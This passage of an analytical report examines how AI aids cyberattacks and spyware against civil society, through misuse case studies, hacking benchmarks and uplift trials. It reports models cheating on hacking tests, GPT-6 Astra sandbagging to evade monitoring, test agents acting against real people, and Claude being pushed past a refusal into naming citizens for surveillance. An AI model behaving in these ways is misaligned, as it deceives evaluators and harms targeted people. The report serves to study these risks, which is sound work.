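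Even if the figure is accurate, it gives only an upper limit on the saving. If people still do 10% of the work, the same staff could run at most ten times as many operations. But the staff also had to check Claude's claims, and if that took another 10% of the original effort, the gain would fall to fivefold. Neither calculation measures success, and Anthropic has no estimate of how many of the 30 targets the group would have breached without AI.

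GREYVIBE is better evidence that AI helps weaker attackers. WithSecure considers it a group of low to moderate sophistication that relies heavily on language models and repeatedly fails to protect its operations. A WithSecure researcher said the group uses AI to fill gaps in its abilities. SecurityWeek's *Russia-Linked ‘GreyVibe’ Attackers Use AI to Supercharge Cyberattacks* reports that the group used ChatGPT and Gemini, among other tools, and that WithSecure isn't sure whether the group is criminal, state-run or a mix. The flawed malware was probably written with AI's help, but AI may not have caused the flaws, since inexperienced programmers make such mistakes without it.

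Cisco Talos also found that results depend heavily on the user's skill. Novices got programs that worked to some extent but couldn't improve them, while experts built tools that surprised the researchers. One operator of moderate skill had a list of 9,180 possible victims and got data from 54, about 0.6%. In another case, an AI system tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. By contrast, operators using a largely automated attack framework broke into organisations across Southeast Asia, with little sign of refusals by the models.

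GREYVIBE fits the NCSC's 2024 forecast that less-skilled attackers would gain most from AI. But Cisco Talos's experts seem to have gained at least as much as its novices. That is worrying if spyware vendors, which have experienced researchers, are using AI in the same way.

For civil society, the hacktivist case may be the most important in the table. One person broke into at least 14 organisations and looked for the login sessions of a news outlet's editorial staff. The attacker also took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions. They then combined the stolen material with older leaks, tens of millions of rows in all, and published a service that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. Skilled individuals could break into badly defended websites before AI, so the break-ins alone don't show much uplift.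 The search service is stronger evidence, because cleaning and linking that much data is tedious work that one person would struggle to finish without AI.

Mali's system comes closest to automating the reading of private communications. A consultant used Claude to build the platform, Lakana 360, which collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile operators. It uses a language model to write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from this feature. Human rights groups have documented the detention and abduction of journalists and opposition figures by Malian security services. The platform intercepts network traffic rather than infecting phones, so unlike Pegasus, it can't read encrypted messages. But an agency could presumably use similar software on data from spyware.

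### How far to trust these accounts

AI companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse, so they can't show how common such operations are. The cases also come mostly from one company's models, while an operation can be spread across several companies that each see part of it. For example, Anthropic looked into a Kenyan propaganda campaign only after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform.

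These companies can't see how an agency uses a model that runs on its own computers. Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, but this didn't affect the platform, which the government had already deployed with a local model. Klein told Axios that other actors have moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. As companies get better at catching misuse, more of it may shift to models they can't monitor, so reported cases could fall even as misuse increases.

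Security firms can partly fill this gap because they study attackers' and victims' machines. Cisco Talos, for example, found people using uncensored models, but its logs come from attackers careless enough to leave them behind. WithSecure could watch GREYVIBE for months only because the malware was flawed. Careful groups are less likely to appear in such reports, so the published errors probably make attackers' use of AI look clumsier than it is.

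The reports also lack a baseline, so they are much better evidence that attackers use AI than of how much it helps them. Anthropic's statement that an operation would once have needed a team is an expert judgement, and nobody has tested it by giving the same job to a team without AI. Some numbers come from the attackers themselves. An Iranian organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, but it may have been trying to impress its superiors.

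Anthropic has commercial reasons to appear vigilant, and dramatic accounts of what Claude can do help promote it. Its admissions of failure are more credible because they go against those interests. For example, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a Chinese security operation, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software in Iran. All the surveillance cases involved models less capable than its best, so keeping its best models restricted would not have prevented them.

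### Have spyware vendors used AI against civil society?

No public case shows a mercenary spyware vendor using AI to infect the phones of journalists or activists, or to read what it took from them. The closest case involves S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account whose user was working for S2T or on its behalf.

The account used Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, political leaning and demographic group, and to write briefings in the style of Arabic government reports. It labelled some of these users, who were members of the diaspora, as supporters or opponents of the government, so the work could have helped a government find its critics. The account had also prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts.

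The case for calling S2T a spyware vendor rests on a leaked company brochure. The journalism network Forbidden Stories reported in 2023 that the brochure advertised phishing, device hacking, and fake accounts for infiltrating private chat groups. Anthropic's findings match the profiling described in the brochure, but Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the later steps had been used on real targets. In this case, a company that has offered to carry out the whole attack chain used AI for the first step, choosing targets.

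The lack of a clearer case is weak evidence that vendors aren't using AI. A vendor's private exploits are its most valuable property, so it has a strong reason to run a model on its own machines instead of sending code to an American company. But vendors aren't always so careful. Intellexa discussed its work on Microsoft Teams and reached customers' systems through commercial remote-desktop software, and whoever worked on the S2T project used Claude. If many vendors relied on hosted models, AI companies would have some chance of noticing.

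The leaked Intellexa video dates from 2023, and the WhatsApp testimony is mostly about events between 2018 and 2020. This evidence is too old to show what a vendor can do with the AI agents that state groups and lone hackers now use.

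## Automated tests of AI hacking ability

Outsiders can rarely see how a spyware vendor uses AI, but they can test the AI itself. In an automated test, a program gives an AI system a hacking task, lets it work without human help and checks the result. This measures what the AI can do on its own, not how much it helps a human hacker (uplift). AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute run such tests before a model's release.

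The tasks come in three main kinds: puzzles, real flaws in real software, and simulated networks.

### Puzzle sets

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each task, the AI must get past a security measure to find a secret piece of text, called a flag. It receives a short description, starting files and a computer on which it can run commands. Some tasks also include a server to attack. The AI scores one point for the correct flag and nothing otherwise.

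Each task's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. This is more objective than expert ratings, though the fastest team is probably much quicker than a typical hacker. In 2024, the best models solved only tasks that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less. By June 2026, Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of Epoch AI's review.

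Most puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a phone exploit often needs several flaws used in sequence. Zhang and colleagues also checked that every task had a solution, but a researcher trying to break into an iPhone doesn't know whether a usable flaw exists and has to decide when to give up.

### Real flaws in real software

*CVE-Bench* (2025) uses 40 flaws in web applications, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. The AI attacks a working copy of the application and succeeds if it achieves a defined result, such as running its own code on the server. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes two levels of difficulty, one where the AI gets a description of the flaw and one where it has to find the flaw itself. The best score rose from 12.5% in March 2025 to 90% in February 2026, although the later figure covers only 34 of the 40 tasks.

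*CyberGym* (2025) is much larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The AI gets the program's code and a description of the flaw, and must write a test that triggers it. The top score was about 20% in 2025. By June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. But the AI doesn't have to take control of anything, so a high score is only weak evidence that it can build a working attack. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), covers the whole process from finding a flaw to fixing it.

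*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures the dollar impact of AI attackers and defenders on real systems. SaferAI's most pessimistic estimates assumed an AI that could solve every task in both Cybench and BountyBench. AI now comes close to doing so on Cybench.

Newer tests require the AI to turn a flaw into an exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two. ExploitBench gives the AI 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, together with their fixes. It awards partial credit for 16 milestones on the way to running the attacker's own code. ExploitGym has 869 known flaws, including some in V8 and the core of Linux, and gives no partial credit.

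FrontierCyber, a test by the AI security company Irregular, is closer to what a spyware developer does. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the AI gets an objective and a piece of current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so the predictions evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for this model.

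### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which researchers can test attacks safely. An AI tested on a range has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in sequence and recover when one fails. Designers can make a range harder by adding steps, strengthening its security or leaving out any deliberately weak route.

The Last Ones, a cyber range from the AI Security Institute, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

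The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security and no planted attack route. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished.

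A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs could still fail in others. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But the difference between 78% and 100% may not matter much to an attacker, who could repeat a failed run if nobody noticed it.

### Scores in late 2026

The table compares two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) and GPT-5.6 Sol (released in July). The figures come from OpenAI, Irregular, the AI Security Institute and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives the numbers behind several of OpenAI's charts.

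| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known browser flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | Exploit browser flaws disclosed in June–August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Analyse 262 programs without their source code, in one try | 55.9% | 88.0% |
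| Sandbox Bench | Attack 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal systems | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete ten long, multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | Break into a simulated company network | 0% | 100% |

SRE-Bench is especially relevant to spyware because much of an iPhone's software is closed, so spyware vendors have to work out what it does without the source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks when given four tries at each program. The programs came from only 19 originals, all written privately for the test, and are presumably far smaller than a phone's operating system.

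Anthropic uses some of the same tests. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at finding flaws but was still far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. This supports iVerify's view that finding and exploiting flaws are separate skills. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 as the strongest models for hacking it had released.

### What the tests cover

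In the next table, "direct" means the AI performs that step on the kind of software spyware operators attack. "Proxy" means the test measures a related skill on a different or simplified target. "No" means the test doesn't measure the step.

| Test | 1. Choosing the target | 2. Obtaining a way in | 3. Delivering it | 4. Installing the spyware | 5. Collecting data | 6. Using the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
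| Cybench | No | Proxy | No | Proxy | No | No |
| CVE-Bench and BountyBench | No | Proxy | No | Proxy | No | No |
| CyberGym | No | Proxy | No | No | No | No |
| SRE-Bench | No | Proxy | No | No | No | No |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | No | Direct, for known flaws | No | Proxy | No | No |
| FrontierCyber | No | Direct | No | Proxy | No | No |
| Cyber ranges | No | Proxy | No | Proxy | Proxy | No |

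The tests mostly measure how well AI can find a way into a system, which is what an established spyware vendor spends much of its money on. They measure almost nothing that a hack-for-hire crew does. Their proxy for data collection, moving through an office network in search of passwords, is also loose because it has little in common with copying messages from a phone.

FrontierCyber is the only test in the table with a published result on an up-to-date phone. GPT-6 Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. This flaw was previously unknown, but an attacker would first have to get such an app onto the phone. OpenAI reports that FrontierCyber uncovered other such flaws affecting phones, but neither company describes a remote takeover of a complete phone.

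No test in the table measures whether an AI can deceive a person. Zero Energy has no real users to send a message to. The phishing experiments do measure deception, but they need hundreds or thousands of human recipients, so a company can't easily repeat them for each new model.

The tests also leave out the analysis of a private individual's messages, photos or contacts. Evidence on that step comes from reports of real misuse, such as the MEK-linked operation that analysed 52,000 messages. OpenAI's choice of threats helps explain the gap. Its worst-case hacking scenarios are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and a major intrusion into the financial system. A government hacking one journalist's phone falls outside these scenarios, even if it uses the same exploits.

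### Exhausted tests

A test on which every new model scores close to 100% can't show which model is better, or by how much. OpenAI retired CVE-Bench and its internal puzzle set for this reason. Replacements soon become too easy as well. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the two Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it.

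An easy test is still useful when a model fails it. A model that can't solve a one-hour puzzle with a generous budget and no safeguards almost certainly can't build an iPhone exploit chain by itself, because that takes harder versions of the same skills. Cybench could therefore help rule out this risk for a small model that a hack-for-hire crew runs on its own computers. It couldn't rule out a smaller benefit, such as saving an expert an hour of routine work.

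This argument also assumes that the model tried to pass the test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitoring. OpenAI has not reported the model doing this on its own in a hacking test, but the finding makes failure alone less reassuring.

A model that fails a hard test may still be able to succeed occasionally. GPT-6 Astra solved none of FrontierCyber's seven Elite challenges, but if it had an independent 10% chance of solving each one, it would fail all seven 48% of the time. A 10% success rate might be very useful to a vendor that could afford many attempts.

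Models may also remember the answers to old tests. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control. OpenAI therefore thinks the model's 100% score may be inflated. Its 39% score on newer flaws is a better guide to how well it can exploit unfamiliar ones. However, memory probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 100% counts the best of five attempts, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full success.

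Models can also get credit by cheating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks and found it in all five. Test makers have responded with stricter checks. ExploitGym, for example, uses a second AI to confirm that the model exploited the intended flaw and didn't take a shortcut. Checks can also be faulty: OpenAI found that SEC-Bench Pro's public grader couldn't reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered, and added its own review.

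### Simplified targets

Many targets lack some of the protection that real products have. ExploitBench uses V8 alone, not the complete Chrome browser. In one FrontierCyber challenge, GPT-6 Astra took control of part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that would normally contain the attack.

Success in a simplified test is less alarming than success against the real product, but sometimes only slightly. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a widely used browser without their guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours, and the experts then realised that the version they had supplied lacked some of the usual protections. They told the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Phones have different barriers, and OpenAI also gave the model the browser's source code, so this result doesn't show how long the same step would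 take on an iPhone.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error made Zero Energy easier than the institute intended by giving the models too much access to internal systems at the start. The models had no passwords, but they effectively began with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do after breaking in than of how well it can break in. The institute plans to test the two separately.

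Testers sometimes make a test less realistic to keep it safe. In an earlier test, the AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and some of the agents took action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest tests and tightened control of internet access before resuming. Zero Energy ran without internet access. Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so this precaution may lead the institute to underestimate the models.

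### Absent defenders

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. Thesis9 points out that, because of this, the result can't show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. For a bank, this is a large gap in the test.

The lack of defenders in a test matters much less for civil society, because a freelance reporter has no security team either. An unwatched network may even be a fair model of a small NGO's office. The defenders who matter most to a reporter work at Apple, Google and Citizen Lab. They usually act after the attack, by warning victims and fixing the flaw, and a simulated security team wouldn't reproduce that.

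Stealth still matters to spyware vendors. Irregular tests it separately, with tasks that require the AI to avoid security measures. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%, so this skill hardly improved, while the others improved sharply. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) also includes defences on the target machines, and found that leading models could get past some of them.

### Cost and budget

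A success rate doesn't show whether an attack is worth attempting. If each attempt costs $100 and one in 20 works, a success costs $2,000 on average. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked.

Testers have begun to report costs. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Irregular estimates that GPT-6 Astra's successes cost roughly a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for.

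These costs cover running the model but leave out the people who set up the attack and check the results. They also lack the relevant human comparison, which is what skilled hackers would charge to break into the same network. Some news coverage contrasted the model's five hours with the institute's five months, but as Thesis9 observes, the institute spent that time building the range, not attacking it.

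Scores depend on how much time and how many tokens a model is given, and on the software around it. Zhang and colleagues found that web search and a fuller command window improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on Cybench but worsened GPT-4o's. The institute says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. According to *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the model's scores were still rising as its token limit increased.

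Different set-ups also make comparisons between companies unreliable. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) tested several open models on CyberGym using the same software, but had to use the developers' own figures for closed models. Published results for the same model on the same range can conflict too. According to dig.watch, when GPT-5.5 was tested in spring 2026, no model had completed the institute's Cooling Tower range, which simulates an industrial control system. But jc-aiwiki's summary of Epoch AI's June review lists 3 successes in 10 attempts for Mythos Preview.

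A test can be useful without finding the upper limit of a model's ability. One verified success shows that the model can do the task, whatever software it used, so the AI Security Institute calls its Zero Energy result a floor. Failures are harder to interpret, because a vendor with a research budget like NSO's could spend thousands of times more on a single target than the institute spent on a typical run. Plotting success against tokens used, as OpenAI does for ExploitGym, at least shows whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

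### Safeguards switched off

The AI Security Institute tested all the models on Zero Energy with their hacking safeguards disabled, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect public use. A member of the public who asked the released model to break into a company would face refusals and monitoring, so a hack-for-hire crew with an ordinary subscription can't count on the ability the test measured.

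Testing without safeguards is still the right choice for measuring capability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. It also measures the ability an attacker could gain by getting past the safeguards, stealing the model or obtaining legitimate access to a less restricted version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model as Mythos but has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. A spyware vendor that got through the vetting for Mythos might therefore gain the ability measured in tests without safeguards.

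Companies test safeguards separately from hacking ability, often by sending a model requests designed to trick it. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker adjusts its approach over several messages, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This is a better measure of how well safeguards resist a persistent adversary than an average refusal rate. But OpenAI recognises that a user could split an attack into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several sessions or accounts.

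To estimate the danger from a public model, an analyst needs to know how much of an attack someone could complete with the safeguards on. An analyst can't calculate this by multiplying the Zero Energy success rate by the share of requests that get past the safeguards. An attack takes many requests, some of which the model might allow, and a determined attacker learns from each refusal.

### Withheld results and outside checks

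OpenAI hasn't named the browser or operating system that GPT-6 Astra broke into, and Irregular describes the flaws it found only in general terms. Both say that some affected systems may still be vulnerable. This is a good reason to withhold the details, since a spyware vendor could use them before users had updated. There is also a case for keeping the tasks private, as Google DeepMind did with its 50 challenges, because a model can't memorise unpublished answers.

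Outsiders must take some of OpenAI's most important claims on trust. Someone who can't see the browser's configuration can't judge how realistic the attack was. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in its model looking powerful. But it admits that the first browser build lacked protections and that the model's ExploitBench score may be inflated, which makes the rest of its account more credible.

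OpenAI and Irregular say they are reporting the flaws to the software's makers, who can confirm whether the flaws are real and serious. Once a fix is out, the two companies could name the product, and outside experts could study what the model found.

Outsiders can also run the public tests. The code and data for Cybench are public, and *AgentCyberRange* provides an open range for the same purpose. But the large tests take a lot of resources to run, so *Feyospace-v1* used a sample of 200 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks during development. An outsider who gets a lower score than OpenAI also can't easily show that OpenAI was wrong, because the public model's safeguards might explain the difference.

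A second tester with privileged access can avoid that problem. Irregular and the AI Security Institute both tested GPT-6 Astra, and the institute's Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's own assessment that the model is highly capable. But both needed OpenAI's cooperation to test it without safeguards, and most researchers and NGOs won't get that cooperation. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with others on ExploitBench. They published 95% confidence intervals with the scores, so readers can see which differences between models might be due to chance.

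## Trials that compare people with and without AI

Unlike an automated test, an uplift trial includes the person using the AI. Some participants get AI, others don't, and both groups attempt the same tasks. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should be about equally skilled and motivated, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI. The phishing experiments compared messages in a similar way. Comparing hackers is harder because each data point requires a person to spend hours attacking a computer.

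### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants who attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly gave half of them access to AI and the other half none. It also sorted participants into skill tiers, including novices and more technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

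The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three "attack chains", by which RAND means sequences of hacking puzzles. No challenge required participants to choose a person to spy on, deceive that person or read their messages.

Participants with AI had eight hours. They used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots, not as agents that carry out attacks themselves.

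AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

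Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. It would help to know which mattered more, because a paid hacker already has a reason to continue, while a volunteer may give up without encouragement.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help available from public models with their safeguards on, unlike the AI Security Institute's own tests on simulated networks. It is a better guide than those tests to what an ordinary subscriber could do, but a worse guide to what an attacker running an unrestricted model could do.

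### What a non-significant result means

A difference is usually considered statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when AI had no effect. A difference can fail this test because AI doesn't help, or because the trial had too few people to show that it does. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size.

RAND's summary doesn't give the size of each group, but dividing 157 people evenly between two tiers and two conditions would put about 39 in each. If 30% of novices could complete the easiest chain without AI and 48% could with it, a trial with 39 novices per group would have only about a 37% chance of finding a significant difference. An 80% chance would require about 114 novices per group, or 228 in total, which is more than the 157 people in both of RAND's tiers combined.

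Under the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval around an 18-point difference would run from about −3 to 39 points. AI might have slightly reduced the number of novices who finished, or more than doubled it.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is weaker still, because it combines the uncertainty of both estimates. With groups of 39, the 13-point gap between their gains would have a margin of error of roughly 31 points. The results fit the NCSC's 2024 forecast that less-skilled attackers would gain most, but are only slight evidence for it.

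Almost nobody finished the harder chains, which makes it hard to detect an effect of AI. If AI raised the completion rate from 0.5% to 2%, a fourfold uplift, there would still be about a 21% chance that none of the 78 people with AI finished. That increase would matter to an attacker who could recruit 500 people and keep the best ten, even though the average participant would still fail.

A trial can also miss an effect for reasons unrelated to its size. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in various fields. Some worried that people in the group without AI would use it anyway, which would shrink the measured difference. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, so people who joined at different times could have received different amounts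 of help. Skill with AI also matters, because a novice who has never used a chatbot may gain little on the first day and much more after six months.

RAND's trial used five models, which adds a similar difficulty. If participants divided evenly among them, each model had about 16 users, far too few to tell whether GPT-5 helped more than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. An attacker would presumably pick the most useful model, so an average across all five could understate the help available to them.

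### Speed among those who finish

Another problem with the speed results is that RAND compared only the novices who finished, with and without AI, and AI may have changed who finished. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but it doesn't do the same for the finishers.

The table shows four invented novices, and how each would do with and without AI.

| Novice | Without AI | With AI |
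|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| B | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| C | Gives up | 6 hours |
| D | Gives up | 7 hours |
| Average among finishers | 3 hours | 4 hours |

AI helps all four people, yet the average finisher takes an hour longer because C and D now finish and their times enter the average. The error can also go the other way. If the AI's refusals frustrated the slowest people into quitting, the average finishing time would fall even if AI hadn't sped up anyone.

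More of RAND's novices finished the easiest chain with AI. If the extra finishers were slow, like C and D, the figure of 2.2 understates the time AI saved. If a chatbot gave a few people the answer early on, the figure might mostly reflect their times. It would be safer to include everyone and compare how many had finished by certain times. In the invented example, AI raises the number who finish within two hours from one to two, and within eight hours from two to four.

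IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-ranked teams with AI in a hacking competition solved more challenges than lower-ranked teams without it, but were 12.5% slower. The slower pace could be a hindrance, as the headline says, but it could equally mean that AI got weak teams through challenges they would otherwise have abandoned.

### Other studies of hackers with AI

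Counting steps as well as completed attacks can give a small trial more data per person. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) reports a trial that did this with 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight simple hacking tasks. Novices with AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average than novices with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). The difference was statistically significant with a quarter as many people as in RAND's trial.

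A second analysis of the same data, which treated each task as a separate small experiment, gave a less clear result. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen participant with AI code would outperform one without, where 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues say the result was not significant because there were only eight tasks, which is plausible. But with so few tasks, the benefit also might not hold on a different set.

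Weaker participants reportedly closed 47% of the gap to the top performers when they had AI code. I expect part of any such gain would occur without AI, because people selected for a bad first result tend to do better the next time.

Only one of these experiments included experts. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code, which spyware developers must do. The 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order. Comparing each person's work under both conditions is efficient. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI help with fixing flaws, calculated at the planning stage that a similar design would need 60 people to detect a medium-sized effect.

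Basque and colleagues graded each participant's explanation of the program from 0 to 8, then divided the grade by the minutes taken. AI raised the novices' rate by about 98% (p = 0.03) but didn't significantly change the experts'. Basque and colleagues also say that novices with AI matched experts, because the two groups didn't differ significantly. With 24 people in each tier, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups performed equally, just as RAND's results don't show that AI has no effect.

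The measure also rewards stopping early. Someone who scores 2 after 20 minutes gets 0.10 points per minute, while someone who scores 6 after 75 minutes gets 0.08. A spyware developer needs someone like the second person, because a partial understanding of a phone's defences won't produce a working exploit. Some experts did worse with AI, particularly when it reported flaws that weren't there. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, so newer ones may mislead experts less often.

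*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 competitors, mostly undergraduates, through a 24-hour contest with 17 new challenges. All 41 had an AI assistant, so the study can't measure uplift, but it helps explain why uplift can be small. The competitors often wrote poor instructions or left out information the model needed, and this limited them more than the model's reasoning did. The best AI agent working alone would have placed second overall, at a cost of $96.

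In the largest comparison, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and training, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human-only team solved 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

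But the teams weren't randomly assigned. More than half of the human teams solved nothing, and some of them may have signed up and barely taken part. Teams that set up an AI agent for a three-day contest were probably more motivated than that. Motivation may explain much of the 3.2-fold advantage, but it is less likely to explain the smaller advantage among the top teams, which were presumably all trying hard.

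| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people below expert level | Random: AI or no AI | Easiest chain: +18 points for novices, +5 for technical participants; generally not significant |
| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | AI-generated code or internet only | 0.88 more steps with AI code |
| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices, 24 experts | Each person with and without AI, in random order | Novices' rate up about 98%; no significant change for experts |
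| Tang and colleagues | 41 competitors | No group without AI | An agent alone would have placed second |
| Hack The Box | 1,078 teams | Teams chose whether to use AI | 73% against 46% solved at least one challenge |

### How quickly the results aged

RAND's finding that people rarely completed the harder chains was already out of date when it was published. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team tested Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, on the same challenges with two Anthropic models available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

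No novices took part, so this wasn't a second uplift trial. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install the agent could now do the same, which is reasonable for these challenges given how little the researchers contributed. The times and costs may be slightly too low because one model built on progress another had already made on the same system.

Between the trial and the retest, the models improved and the agent took over the work that participants had done by hand. RAND didn't test the two changes separately. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that using an agent matters a lot, because an agent doesn't depend on a novice to describe the problem well or follow its advice correctly.

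Failures caused by bad advice may also disappear as models improve. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined a biology trial that had found little benefit from AI in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The trial's mid-2025 models had often given participants wrong advice on points that 2026 models get right. If participants in RAND's trial failed for similar reasons, repeating it with current chatbots could produce a quite different result.

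Models have improved further since April. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called on all organisations to reconsider their risks. RAND's 18 and 5 points are therefore best read as estimates of uplift from the chatbots of 2025 rather than from today's models.

### From trial participants to real attackers

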